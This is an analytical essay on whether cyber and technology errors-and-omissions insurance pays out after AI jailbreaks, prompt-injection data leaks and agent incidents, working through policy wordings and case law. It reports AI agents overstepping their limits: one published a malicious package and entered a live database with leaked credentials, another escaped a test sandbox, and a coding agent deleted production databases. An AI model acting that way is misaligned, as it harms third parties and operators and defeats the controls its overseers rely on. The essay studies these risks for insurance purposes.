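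The term "computer system" is easier to apply. Both insurers include software in it, and a language model running on a company's servers is software. Tom Hughes, director of underwriting at the International Underwriting Association (IUA), a London trade body for insurers, told a conference in June 2026 that common definitions of computer systems in cyber policies are certain to include generative AI as companies now use it (Insurance Times, 2026). He warned that insurers may therefore be providing cover they never intended, which is the problem of silent AI.

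Hughes is probably right about the definition, but meeting it satisfies only one condition. A model can be part of a computer system without every bad answer being a failure of that system's security. The warning matters most when an event plainly meets the other conditions, because the insurer could not then deny coverage by arguing that a model is not a computer system.

### A registered user obtains harmful text

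Suppose a customer with a paid account jailbreaks the integrator's research assistant, which runs on the integrator's own servers, and obtains dangerous instructions. The customer does nothing else to the system.

The insurer would say that the jailbreak was misuse of a working service. The customer had permission to log in and type questions, took no confidential data, and left the assistant running normally for everyone else. The safeguard that failed was meant to protect the public from the model's answers, not to protect the computer.

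The integrator would reply that permission to use a service does not include permission to defeat its controls. If the terms of service forbid jailbreaking, the customer has used the system in a way the integrator did not authorise. That fits the fourth result in the council's policy rather well, because the words "in a manner" refer to how someone used the system as well as whether they were allowed in. Chubb's wording is less helpful to the integrator. Unauthorised "use" might include a jailbreak, but the wording also requires malice or fraud. A customer planning an attack might meet that requirement, but a curious student or a researcher like those at Mindgard would not.

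### How courts have treated authorised users

The insurer's best American precedent is *Universal American Corp. v. National Union* (2015). Universal American, a health insurer, lost more than $18 million to claims for treatment that patients never received. Its policy covered the fraudulent entry of data into its computer system. New York's highest court held that this wording covered hacking and similar intrusions, but not false content that authorised users submitted. A jailbreaker with an account is also an authorised user who submits deceptive content.

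*Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance* (2018) helps the integrator. Fraudsters sent Medidata emails containing code that made its email system display a senior executive's name and picture, and an employee transferred about $4.8 million. The insurer, a Chubb company, argued that nobody had hacked the system, but a federal appeals court found that the policy covered the loss because the code had manipulated the email system itself. The integrator could say that a jailbreak prompt does the same to a model. The comparison is imperfect because a jailbreak prompt is ordinary text, which the model processes like any other. Both cases also concerned fraud cover with different wording, so neither settles what "security failure" means.

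Courts have considered authorisation more often under computer crime laws. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal hacking statute, because he was entitled to obtain that information and only his purpose was improper. The insurer would argue that the jailbreaker was likewise entitled to query the model. The integrator would reply that the jailbreaker, unlike the sergeant, had to get past a barrier. The Court left open whether limits found only in contracts or policies can make access unauthorised, so breaching the terms of service may not be enough.

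English law, which governs the council's policy, is more favourable to the integrator. In a 1999 extradition case, *ex parte Allison*, an American Express employee was allowed to open only the customer accounts assigned to her but opened others. The House of Lords treated that access as unauthorised, although she had a valid login. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. That reasoning is close to the integrator's argument that inviting questions does not necessarily mean inviting hostile ones.

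These criminal cases are only a guide to what an insurance contract means. Even if a court accepted the reply in full, the integrator would have shown only that the use was unauthorised. It would still have to show that the security of its computer systems failed, which is the weakest part of its case.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a security failure could depend on the type of safeguard. A filter that screens requests before they reach the model resembles familiar security software, which also inspects incoming data and blocks some of it. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but does not keep anyone out. An integrator whose filter failed therefore has a better argument than one that relied on Kimi's refusals alone. In either case, a court might hesitate to separate "AI security" from "computer security" when security firms such as Mindgard sell tests for jailbreaks.

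The insurer would probably win under Chubb's wording unless the jailbreaker meant harm, and might well win even then. The case is closer under the council's policy, though the insurer still has the better argument. There is no dispute if the customer downloads open weights and jailbreaks them on a private computer, because the affected system then belongs to the customer and neither Moonshot nor the integrator has suffered a security failure on its own systems.

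The insurer may also have little to pay. The likely losses are the costs of an investigation and of defending a lawsuit. The council's policy covers such a lawsuit only if the claim is *for* a security failure, a data breach or a privacy violation. A lawsuit against the laboratory would be hard to describe in those terms and fits better under technology errors-and-omissions cover.

### Coalition's AI endorsement

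An endorsement to the council's policy adds an "AI security event" to the definition of a security failure. It defines the event as "the failure of security of computer systems caused by any artificial intelligence technology" and gives machine learning and prompt injection (feeding a model text that makes it disregard its operator's instructions) as examples of how this might happen. The endorsement is affirmative cover because it expressly insures a kind of AI-related loss.

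It looks like a substantial extension, but the four results still apply. Let *F* stand for a failure of security, *R* for one of the four results, and *A* for an AI cause. The original trigger was

*F* and *R*,

and the endorsement adds

*F* and *A* and *R*.

Anything that meets the second test already met the first. Taken literally, the endorsement adds no security failure that the original definition left out.

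The endorsement can still help a policyholder because it gives prompt injection as an example, which makes it hard for the insurer to claim that typed words can never cause a security failure. Courts also prefer not to treat part of a contract as redundant, so a policyholder could argue that the endorsement must widen the meaning of *F*. Both sides can quote Coalition's (2024) announcement of the endorsement in North America, which describes the purpose as clarifying what the policies cover and then says that the new text expands the definition.

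To bring a pure content jailbreak within the endorsement, the integrator would first argue that jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. This is a reasonable claim, because OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies it that way. Other specialists reserve "prompt injection" for attacks on an application that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. The integrator would then argue that the jailbreak resulted in unauthorised use. The insurer would answer that prompt injection is only an example of how security can fail, so the endorsement still requires a security failure. The endorsement improves the integrator's chances of coverage but does not guarantee it.

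Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) lists four AI-related claims it would cover: a wire transfer induced by a cloned voice, an AI-generated post that disparages a competitor, a chatbot that wrongly shares personal data, and an outage at an AI customer service tool. None involves a user extracting dangerous instructions, so the examples do not settle whether a jailbreak is covered. The article also promises that a business will not have to argue over whether a language model's failure is a wrongful act. But the council's endorsement does not change the definition of a wrongful act, and the council did not buy technology errors-and-omissions cover in any case. The promise may depend on the newer American form, which Coalition (2025) began using for much of its US business in April 2025. A buyer concerned about jailbreaks should ask the insurer to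 state in the policy whether they are covered.

### Code on the host's systems

Mindgard believes attackers could run code through a jailbroken K2.6, a risk that fits a cyber policy much better. According to Albanian Daily News, the firm was also confident that attackers could connect to the internet, which would make the model a possible base for attacks on others. Nobody has publicly reported an attacker doing either.

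Suppose someone did, and the company hosting the model had the same terms as the council. The attacker would have used the host's computers in an unauthorised manner, which is the fourth result, and malicious code might have travelled from them to other people's systems, which is the second. Chubb's requirement of malice would rarely be an obstacle either.

The remaining dispute would be about how far the attacker got. Many AI services deliberately let a model run code inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, and some also let it browse the internet. If the code stayed inside the sandbox and used only the connections provided, the insurer could argue that there was no security failure. If the code reached the host's other files or networks, that argument would fail.

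A host could have losses to claim for, including the cost of forensic investigators, data restoration and income lost during an outage. The owners of systems attacked from its servers might also sue. If the host rents computing power, the attacker could run up its bill. The council's policy has a separate section for fraudulent use of such services, with a limit of £100,000.

A breach can also occur without any loss. K3's escape from a test environment in August caused no direct harm, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). An insurer might accept that such an event was a security failure and still owe at most the cost of investigating it.

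### A chatbot leaks customer data

The third case has a much clearer answer. Coalition's *AI Advancements Are Reshaping Cyber Insurance Coverage* gives the example of a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions by consulting internal databases. An attacker uses a prompt injection to make the chatbot disclose confidential health records, which Coalition calls a security failure.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker gives a chatbot instructions without talking to it, by hiding them in a document, web page or email that the model later reads. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything.

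The hospital would have a good claim even if a court found no security failure. The council's policy separately covers data breaches, including any disclosure of personal information that the policyholder did not authorise. Chubb also covers a policyholder's failure to protect or properly control personal information. Neither insurer could defeat the claim by showing that the chatbot was open to the public and the attacker was allowed to message it.

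The losses are also familiar to insurers. The hospital may have to hire investigators and lawyers, notify patients, pay for credit monitoring, and deal with regulators and lawsuits. The main dispute might be about information that isn't personal, because the council's policy protects another company's confidential information only if the policyholder has signed a confidentiality agreement or has a legal duty to keep it secret.

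An insurance claim over text that tricks a model is strong when the model discloses personal data and doubtful when it produces a weapon recipe. Cyber insurance developed largely around stolen data, and the law gives people rights over their personal data that nobody has over general knowledge of biology.

### An agent enters someone else's system

An AI agent is a model that can produce text and also take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models acted against real systems during a partner's cybersecurity tests. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) describes the main sequence of events for insurance readers.

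The partner gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise about a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model published three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes security companies were running all 15 to scan new packages. One of the computers leaked login details, which the model used to enter a live database. PyPI removed the package after about 90 minutes.

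The database's owner would have a simple claim under the council's wording, because an outsider used leaked credentials to enter its system, and it doesn't matter that the outsider was software. Under Chubb's form, the claim could depend on whether an AI agent can act maliciously. According to Hinton, Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which suggests it didn't mean to harm a real company. The owner could avoid that question by claiming for a failure of its network security, because a malicious act is only one example of such a failure.

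Coverage is less certain for the company operating the agent. Hinton recalls that the lawyer Erin Kenneally asked in 2025 whether an AI provider's network security cover would apply if customers sued because its agents had broken into systems, destroyed data or spread malicious code. Malicious code passed to other people's computers, which is plainly the second result in the council's wording. But the operator still has to show that its own security failed, and nobody broke into its systems. It could argue that the sandbox was a security control and that the configuration error defeated it.

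The insurer would point out that the partner ran the models without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic switches these off for such tests because they interfere with the work. A control switched off on purpose has not failed in the ordinary sense. If the agent ran on the partner's computers, Anthropic would also need to show that the partner was operating them on Anthropic's behalf under a written contract. This dispute is hypothetical, because no claim on an Anthropic policy has been reported.

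*When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, discusses a similar incident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The firm considers it "far from clear" whether a loss from an agent's autonomous activity is a covered event under current policy wordings. That seems right for the operator, but it is too pessimistic for the victim, whose claim looks much like one after an ordinary hack.

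An agent can also damage its own operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production databases in nine seconds, using credentials with too many permissions. According to the article, cyber wording assumes an intruder, so a policy may not be triggered when a company's own agent uses a valid login. The council's policy, however, also covers a "systems failure", which includes unexpected damage to computer systems without any attack. With that policy, a company in PocketOS's position could probably claim the cost of restoring its data. But the trigger applies only to the policyholder's own losses, so it would not help an operator whose agent had damaged someone else's database.

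### Costs that arise without a lawsuit

A company may spend a lot dealing with a jailbreak before anyone sues, or even if nobody does. First-party cover is more generous in one respect, because both insurers pay for the initial response to a suspected failure.

If Moonshot had had a policy like the council's when Mindgard's email arrived on 27 July, the report of harmful answers might not have given it grounds to suspect a security failure. The possibility that attackers could run code on its systems would have been a much better reason to call in investigators, and the insurer could have paid them even if they found no intrusion.

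Moonshot could not automatically recover the cost of its internal review from the insurer. The council's policy pays for outside forensic and legal work, generally with the insurer's written consent, although the insurer consents in advance to some work by approved firms. Chubb expressly excludes staff wages.

Shutting the service down is harder to insure. If the integrator withdrew its assistant after reading Mindgard's blog post, the council's policy would treat the voluntary shutdown as a systems failure only if the insurer had agreed beforehand and the purpose was to reduce a covered loss. If the policy doesn't cover harm from a content jailbreak, a shutdown to prevent that harm doesn't meet the second condition.

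Suppose the integrator meets both conditions and loses £4,000 a day during five days offline. The council's policy requires an outage of more than eight hours and has a £1,000 retention for this type of loss, so the insurer would pay £19,000. If a court ordered the same shutdown, an exclusion would apply and the insurer would pay nothing. An integrator that expects an order therefore has a reason to ask for its insurer's consent early. Chubb covers lost income only when a malicious computer act causes the interruption, so it would be very difficult to claim for a precautionary shutdown after a researcher's warning.

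Regulators might also ask how a product came to give advice on weapons. The council's policy covers the cost of responding to an official request for information only if the request arises from a security failure or a data breach. Chubb's cover is even narrower, because it applies only when the insured may have broken laws on personal data and related security. A public safety inquiry into biological weapons would not usually involve those laws.

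The council's policy covers profit lost to **bad publicity** after the press or another outlet reveals a security failure that affects the policyholder's customers. If the policy applied to Moonshot, the 14-day waiting period would start with Mindgard's blog post on 12 September, not with the BBC's report at the end of the month. Cover would then run for 180 days, until 25 March 2027. But here too, Moonshot would first have to establish that the jailbreak was a security failure.

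**Repairing the model** may be the largest expense. The insurer may pay for investigators to close the route that an attacker used, but it might not pay to retrain Kimi to resist the next jailbreak. Both insurers exclude the cost of fixing software vulnerabilities from their data-restoration cover, and neither promises to pay for a safer model than the policyholder had before.

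## Whether a failed safeguard is an insured error under technology errors and omissions

A cyber insurer's best argument for not paying after a jailbreak is that the computers were secure and the product gave a bad answer. That argument should help a policyholder who has a technology errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) policy, since these policies cover bad products. How much it helps depends on how the insurer defines the error.

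### What a claimant must allege

An older form from the insurer Beazley (2016) covers a "negligent act, error or omission", or an accidental breach of contract, if it leaves a technology product unable "to perform the function or serve the purpose intended". A claimant has to allege that negligence or a breach of contract kept the product from working as intended.

Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023), a form from an American insurance broker, is much broader. It defines a wrongful act to include any "act, error, omission, or misstatement" in providing technology services, and any breach of contract from failing to meet the agreed specifications. The definition also includes "the provision of Technology Products", so a claim may qualify simply because it arises from a product the policyholder supplied.

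The difference matters where a company can be liable without fault, as under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, because a policy like Beazley's may cover only negligence and breach of contract. American courts have disagreed about whether "negligent" in such policy wording also applies to "error" and "omission". Embroker's wording mostly avoids the problem.

The policyholder must also provide the product or service for payment. PERMA's *What does Technology Errors & Omissions Insurance Generally Cover?*, a guide from an American public-sector insurance body, gives typical definitions. Technology services are computer services, such as hosting and custom programming, that the policyholder performs "for others for a fee". Technology products are hardware or software that it supplies to others "for compensation". The integrator that sells a laboratory assistant built on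 Kimi meets this condition even though Moonshot trained the model, because the definition includes software that the policyholder distributes or licenses as well as software it develops.

But the error has to be the company's, because the model is not a policyholder. Ropes & Gray warns that insurers wrote most tech E&O policies with a human decision-maker in mind, so the wording may not clearly cover a system acting without direct human input. A careful claimant would therefore plead human decisions, such as choosing Kimi without testing it or selling the assistant without a filter.

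The integrator can deny making any error and still have its insurer pay its lawyers. Embroker covers "actual or alleged" wrongful acts, and an American insurer with a duty to defend must usually provide a defense if the allegations, taken as true, would fall within the policy.

### When a refusal fails to perform as intended

Insurers tend to think of an AI error as a wrong answer. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews reports that Daniel Woods, a security researcher at Coalition, thinks errors-and-omissions cover may extend to some incorrect chatbot outputs. But a jailbroken answer about a pathogen may be dangerous because it is correct, so any error would be that the model answered at all.

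The integrator could argue that every successful jailbreak is a product failure, because the only purpose of a refusal is to withhold an answer from people who want it, and a refusal that someone bypasses with clever phrasing doesn't do that.

The insurer would reply that no developer promises that its model will refuse every harmful request. Refusal training is supposed to stop most people most of the time, and a model that does so is working as intended even if someone gets past it with enough effort.

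This reply would also rule out cover for ordinary bugs, since no software company promises code without them, yet companies buy tech E&O cover largely because code has bugs. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 prohibited requests a year and refuses 99% of them. The integrator can expect the assistant to answer about 100 without intending it to answer any. "Intended" most naturally refers to what a product is for, and a forecast of how often it will fail doesn't change that.

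A better argument for the insurer is that the wording concerns the function of the product as a whole. The assistant's main purpose is to help with laboratory work, and it may do that very well even if its refusals occasionally fail. A court would have to decide whether refusing dangerous requests is also one of its functions. The integrator would want to cite sales documents that list safeguards among the assistant's features. If nobody mentioned safeguards when selling it, the insurer's argument is considerably stronger.

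The difficulty of the attack would also matter, mostly as evidence of negligence. If a student can jailbreak the assistant with a trick that has circulated online for a year, the integrator should have tested for it. A new attack that took specialists weeks to develop is less likely to show carelessness, and Beazley's wording requires carelessness or a breach of contract even if the product plainly failed. The integrator has a good argument that a jailbreak is a product failure, but a less certain one that the failure resulted from the kind of error Beazley insures.

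Another kind of policy judges failure against a measured baseline instead of what was "intended". Insurance Business describes cover from Armilla, a firm backed at Lloyd's, that pays if a model's accuracy, reliability or safety falls below the level measured at the start, without anyone having to prove negligence. But the policy insures against deterioration, and a weakness that was in Kimi from the beginning would already be part of the baseline. The cover would better suit an integrator whose supplier issues an update that makes the model easier to jailbreak.

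### Promises and warranties

A contract that states what the assistant is supposed to do makes a failure easier to prove, but it can also take the claim outside the policy.

The Coalition form issued to the town council offers tech E&O cover as an option. The form generally excludes liability under a contract, but with this option the exclusion does not apply to an unintentional breach of a written contract to provide technology. Another exclusion applies to breaches of an express warranty, unless the policyholder promised only skill and care consistent with industry standards. Embroker, by contrast, includes representations and warranties about fitness and performance in its definition of technology services.

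Three hypothetical promises by the integrator show the effect.

| Promise to the customer | How the customer would prove a breach | Coalition | Embroker |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will use the skill and care usual in the industry to prevent dangerous answers | Evidence of what other companies do | The warranty exclusion does not apply | Within the definition of a wrongful act |
| The assistant will refuse at least 98% of 1,000 agreed test requests | Run the test | The exclusion probably applies | Within the definition, as a missed specification |
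| The assistant will never give advice on weapons | Produce one answer | The exclusion applies | Probably within the definition |

Under Coalition's terms, the insurer is least likely to cover the promises that a customer can most easily enforce. The integrator might keep some cover if it would have been liable in negligence without the promise, because the contract exclusion does not apply to liability it would have had anyway.

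Other insurers offer broader cover. At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, advertises tech E&O cover that does not exclude breach of warranties or guarantees, and The Hartford advertises cover that does not exclude contractual liability. An integrator whose customers insist on firm promises should probably look for terms like these before signing.

The integrator should still avoid promising perfection. Hiscox, a British insurer, does not cover claims where the policyholder knew, or ought to have known, when it made the contract that it lacked the technical resources to perform as promised (*Summary of change*, 2025). If the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, a competent integrator ought to know that it cannot guarantee that a model will refuse every time.

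Moonshot's own public statements are more cautious. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that when the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A customer would find it hard to build a breach-of-contract claim on that statement or on Moonshot's email to Mindgard about a "high refusal rate", because the first states an aim, the second describes test results, and neither promises an outcome.

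An integrator that advertised an "unjailbreakable" assistant would be less likely to be covered. Coalition excludes false or misleading advertising from its tech E&O cover, and Embroker excludes claims that arise, or allegedly arise, from deceptive advertising. The customer's lawyers could therefore put the integrator's cover at risk by adding an allegation of deception to an ordinary negligence claim. They have some reason not to, since they would usually want the insurer to fund a settlement.

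### Who is suing, and for what

The laboratory that suspended work is close to the ideal claimant for this kind of insurance, because it paid for the assistant, had a contract with the integrator, and lost money when the product failed. PERMA's examples of past Beazley claims follow the same pattern. In one, a software platform recorded broadband use incorrectly for almost 100,000 customers of a telecommunications company. The company compensated them under a settlement with a regulator, and Beazley helped the software firm resolve the resulting claim.

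Even so, the insurer will not pay for everything the laboratory might want. If the integrator agrees to rebuild the assistant, Coalition excludes the cost of repairing or replacing it, and Corvus, another cyber insurer, excludes the cost of correcting or repeating a service from its definition of damages. Chubb's *PremierTech2 Policy* (2023), an Australian form, has optional extensions for refunds and for the reasonable cost of preventing a claim. The latter extension might help an integrator that suspended its assistant after reading Mindgard's blog post, if Chubb first consented in writing and the weakness in the assistant met the policy's definition of an insured act.

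A claim by a stranger injured in an attack fits tech E&O much less well, mainly because of the kind of loss. The Hartford describes tech E&O as cover for claims over financial damage, and many forms exclude bodily injury. The fact that the stranger never bought anything is a smaller obstacle. Hiscox's *Professional indemnity insurance for technology companies* (2022), a summary of a wording the insurer has since replaced, describes cover for compensation owed to clients "or any other third parties". The breach-of-contract cover applied only to claims by clients, so a stranger would have needed another ground, such as negligence.

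Some insurers have begun to offer broader cover. The American version of the *Technology Product brochure* (2025) from CFC, a London specialist insurer, advertises products and services cover for risks ranging from financial loss to bodily injury. Hiscox (2025) advertises clearer cover for injury caused by faults in technology design, and explicit cover for businesses that use, build or advise on AI. The explicit AI cover would stop an insurer from arguing that AI work falls outside the insured business, but the claimant's allegations would still have to meet the policy's other terms.

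### Free users and free downloads

The integrator charges for its assistant, but Moonshot charges some people for Kimi and gives it to others for free. If Moonshot had a policy with the usual definitions, the words "for a fee" and "for compensation" could be a serious obstacle to coverage.

A paid subscription or other paid access to a hosted model easily satisfies policy wording that requires "a fee" or "compensation". If the attacker used a free account, Moonshot could argue that compensation need not be cash and that free users provide useful data or later become subscribers. This is a reasonable argument for "compensation" but a weaker one for "a fee", which ordinarily means a payment.

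A free download of the weights is even harder to fit within the coverage, because Embroker's definition refers to software "distributed, licensed or sold to others by You for compensation", where "You" is the policyholder. A sale is always for compensation, so the phrase "for compensation" has a purpose only if it also applies to distribution and licensing. This weakens the argument Moonshot might make that the phrase qualifies only "sold" and that free distribution therefore counts.

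Moonshot's better argument is that the definition describes a product, not a particular transaction. If paying customers license Kimi K3, then Kimi K3 is software licensed for compensation, even if this attacker downloaded it free. The insurer would answer that those customers may be buying access to a hosted service rather than licensing the weights. The licence could help Moonshot if it requires some commercial users to pay. The insurer would probably win if a release earned nothing from anyone.

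An integrator that offers laboratories a free trial could face a smaller version of the same problem. If a laboratory jailbreaks the assistant during the trial, the insurer may say that the integrator had not yet supplied anything for compensation. A sentence in an endorsement confirming that trials and free versions meet that requirement would prevent the dispute.

### The integrator's policy, with numbers

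Suppose the integrator has a tech E&O policy with a limit of $10 million, including defence costs, and a retention of $250,000. The laboratory's claim costs $3 million to settle and $1 million to defend. If the claim is covered, the insurer pays

$3 million + $1 million − $0.25 million = $3.75 million,

and $6.25 million of the limit remains for the rest of the policy year.

Hiscox tells policyholders to check whether their limits include defence costs. If defence costs were outside the limit and used up the retention first, the insurer would still pay $3.75 million, but only the $3 million settlement would reduce the limit, leaving the integrator with $7 million of cover.

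The integrator may not want to settle, because other customers might take a settlement as a sign that its safeguards are poor. But under Coalition's terms, if the policyholder refuses a settlement that the insurer recommends and the claimant accepts, the insurer pays only 70% of the extra costs that follow. For example, if the integrator refuses to settle for $3 million, spends another $600,000 on lawyers and is ordered to pay $5 million at trial, the extra cost is $2.6 million. The integrator pays $780,000 of that, on top of its retention.

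Now suppose someone uses the assistant's advice in an attack later that year, and the injured people sue the integrator for $50 million, alleging that it sold the assistant carelessly. That allegation probably meets the definition of a wrongful act, because the integrator supplied the product for money and the wording does not require the claimant to be the buyer.

Cover for bodily injury is doubtful. Coalition's bodily injury exclusion makes no exception for tech E&O, and it removes defence costs as well as damages. Embroker separately covers bodily injury, but only if the injury is a "direct result" of the policyholder's services, no other insurance applies, and the policyholder keeps a general liability policy of at least $1 million. The insurer would argue that an injury inflicted by a criminal is an indirect result of the assistant's answer.

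The integrator could instead claim under Embroker's main tech E&O cover, which has no general exclusion for bodily injury. The insurer would respond that a separate grant of cover for injuries, with strict conditions, would be pointless if the main cover already included them. The insurer's argument is stronger, though the integrator could fairly ask why the insurer didn't state the exclusion expressly.

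Even full cover would leave most of the loss uninsured. If the suit costs $4 million to defend and ends in a $50 million judgment, the defence costs reduce the remaining $6.25 million of cover to $2.25 million, and the integrator owes the other $47.75 million. If the plaintiffs sue in the next policy year and the suit counts as a separate claim, a new $10 million limit applies, but the integrator still owes $44 million. With a loss this large, a dispute over the trigger mostly determines who pays the lawyers and whether the insurer pays the injured people a small part of their damages or nothing.

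General liability policies more commonly cover injury, but they may not help either. Thomas Bentz, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, told Andrews that the industry is still working out whether bodily injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance, and that some losses fit neither. Chubb's Australian form combines technology and general liability cover in one document. Its technology section covers claims from technology acts, and its public and product liability section covers personal injury from an "occurrence" in connection with the business. Each section has its own trigger and limit, and the exclusions could still defeat the claim.

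### One policy or two

Technology firms often need cyber cover as well as errors and omissions cover because their professional mistakes can also lead to cyber problems, according to a podcast from the law firm Barclay Damon. Separate policies work well enough when everyone agrees which kind of problem has occurred, but people could easily disagree about a jailbreak.

Suppose the integrator buys a cyber policy from one insurer and a tech E&O policy from another. After the laboratory sues, the cyber insurer says the assistant's computers were secure and the fault lies in the product. The tech E&O insurer says an outsider attacked the assistant, so this is a cyber incident. Classifying it that way may reduce the payment even if it does not defeat the claim. For example, Hiscox's revised technology wording covers certain cyber incidents that affect a client, such as those arising from hosting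 or security work, but puts a separate annual cap on them. Each insurer could be correct under its own definitions, leaving the integrator with no cover or less than it expected.

A prompt injection that makes the assistant disclose a laboratory's patient records could trigger both policies, because the integrator would have a data breach and a product that failed its customer. Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once. Two policies can provide more money in total, but their insurers may argue over who pays first. Embroker's form pays only above any other valid insurance. If the cyber policy has the same clause, each insurer can claim that the other must pay first. American courts often disregard both clauses and divide the loss between the insurers, but the integrator may have to pay its own lawyers until the dispute is resolved.

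A combined form avoids that dispute and can also reduce the integrator's own share of the loss. Under Coalition's terms, the policyholder pays no more than the largest applicable retention for an event that triggers several parts of the policy. But all the parts share one limit for the event. Two $10 million policies might give the integrator $20 million for the patient records, while under one combined $10 million policy, the cost of notifying patients would reduce what remains for the laboratory's lawsuit.

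Some insurers offer a compromise. CFC's British brochure describes separate limits for each major type of cover, so that one kind of claim does not use up the money for another. Chubb's Australian form also has separate limits for its technology and cyber sections, but its schedule allows an overall cap on both. An integrator comparing such policies should ask what the overall cap is, because a low one could make the separate limits much less useful than they look.

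## Exclusions for weapons, injury, crime and AI

The integrator's policy may be triggered because a court treats the jailbreak as a security failure or because selling an unsafe assistant counts as a wrongful act. Even then, the insurer can refuse to pay if it proves that an exclusion applies. Most exclusions have little effect on the laboratory's claim over suspended work, but several apply to a claim by someone injured in a biological attack.

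### Injury and damaged property

Cyber and tech E&O insurers commonly exclude bodily injury and property damage because companies usually insure those under a general liability policy, the broad cover most businesses carry against accidents. This division stops two insurers from charging for the same risk, and it works as long as the general liability policy covers the injury.

The integrator might argue that it only sold software and that a criminal caused the injuries. A tour company made a similar argument under New York law and lost, according to *Bodily Injury Exclusion in E&O Policy Bars Coverage Under New York Law*, by the law firm Wiley. A bus crash had killed three people and put 32 in hospital, and victims alleged that the tour company was careless in hiring and overseeing the bus company. The tour company's errors-and-omissions policy excluded claims "based upon, arising out of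 or attributable to" bodily injury, and the exclusion barred cover even though the company blamed the driver's independent acts. Such an exclusion depends on the kind of harm rather than who caused it, so it shouldn't matter much that a terrorist acts more independently than a bus driver.

Chubb's cyber form for small businesses defines "bodily injury" to include "mental anguish". If the laboratory's employees sued because they feared infection, the exclusion could apply even if nobody fell ill.

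Property damage is the exclusion that could trouble the laboratory. Insurers often define it to include loss of use of tangible property that isn't physically damaged. If the laboratory sealed its rooms for a month while investigators looked for dangerous material, the insurer could argue that part of the claim is for loss of use of the rooms. That argument is a stretch, because almost any business interruption leaves somebody unable to use a room or a machine, and excluding all such losses would remove much of what companies buy tech E&O insurance for. The argument is stronger if the laboratory sealed a room than if it only paused a project, and the laboratory's lawyers would do well to describe the loss as wages and delayed contracts. If the laboratory had to destroy contaminated equipment, the exclusion would clearly apply to the cost of replacing it.

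### How far the linking words reach

An exclusion names a harm or an event, and a few linking words specify how closely a claim must be connected to it. Those words can matter a great deal to other claimants but make little difference to an injured person, whose claim is for bodily injury however the words are read.

Suppose a university stops using the assistant after the attack and demands $2 million from the integrator to replace it. Nobody at the university was hurt. If the policy excludes claims "for" bodily injury, the exclusion doesn't apply to the university's claim. If it excludes claims "arising out of" bodily injury, the insurer can argue that the exclusion applies because the university would have kept the assistant if nobody had been injured.

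Corvus begins some of its tech E&O exclusions with the very broad phrase "based upon, arising out of, or any way attributable to". American courts often require little more than a but-for connection under such wording, though some read it more narrowly in an exclusion than in a grant of cover. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), a woman attacked in an apartment building sued the owner over poor security. The owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. New York's highest court applied the exclusion because there would have been no claim without the assault. The integrator's position is similar, since it is also accused of carelessly failing to stop someone else's crime.

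"Caused by" usually requires a closer connection, but the excluded cause may not have to be recent or the only cause. In 2021 builders near the University of Exeter found a bomb that German aircraft had dropped in 1942, and its controlled detonation damaged student halls. Exeter's policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". In 2023 the English Court of Appeal held that dropping the bomb was a proximate cause of the damage, alongside the decision to detonate it. Under English law an exclusion generally prevails when an excluded cause and a covered one are both proximate. An insurer could argue by analogy that a biological attack and the integrator's careless sale were both proximate causes of the university's $2 million loss.

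Adding "directly or indirectly" weakens the required connection further. In *Coxe v Employers' Liability* (1916), a train killed an army officer who was walking along a dark railway line to inspect sentries. The officer's accident policy excluded death directly or indirectly caused by war. The court applied the exclusion even though the train was the immediate cause of death.

### Chemical and biological weapons

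The London market has a standard exclusion for these weapons, CL 370, the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Radioactive Contamination, Chemical, Biological, Bio-Chemical and Electromagnetic Weapons Exclusion Clause* (2003). It excludes loss or liability "directly or indirectly caused by or contributed to by or arising from" any such weapon, and overrides anything inconsistent elsewhere in the policy.

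Insurers use exclusions like this mainly because one cause can produce many insured losses, a problem known as accumulation. They also have little history from which to price an attack that might kill thousands. *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), by the Geneva Association (an association of insurance companies) and IFTRIP (a forum of national terrorism pools), cites a database of attacks by non-state groups. Biological agents killed 15 people in those attacks between 1990 and 2023.

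The clause would plainly apply to a successful biological attack. It would probably not apply to the laboratory's claim, because a recipe isn't a weapon and an unbuilt weapon can't have contributed to a loss. It is less clear whether the clause would apply to a failed attempt. If an attacker follows the assistant's advice and releases a harmless culture, the insurer would argue that the attacker used a biological weapon that didn't work, while the policyholder would argue that there was no weapon. Whether the policy covers the cost of evacuating the building could depend on which argument succeeds.

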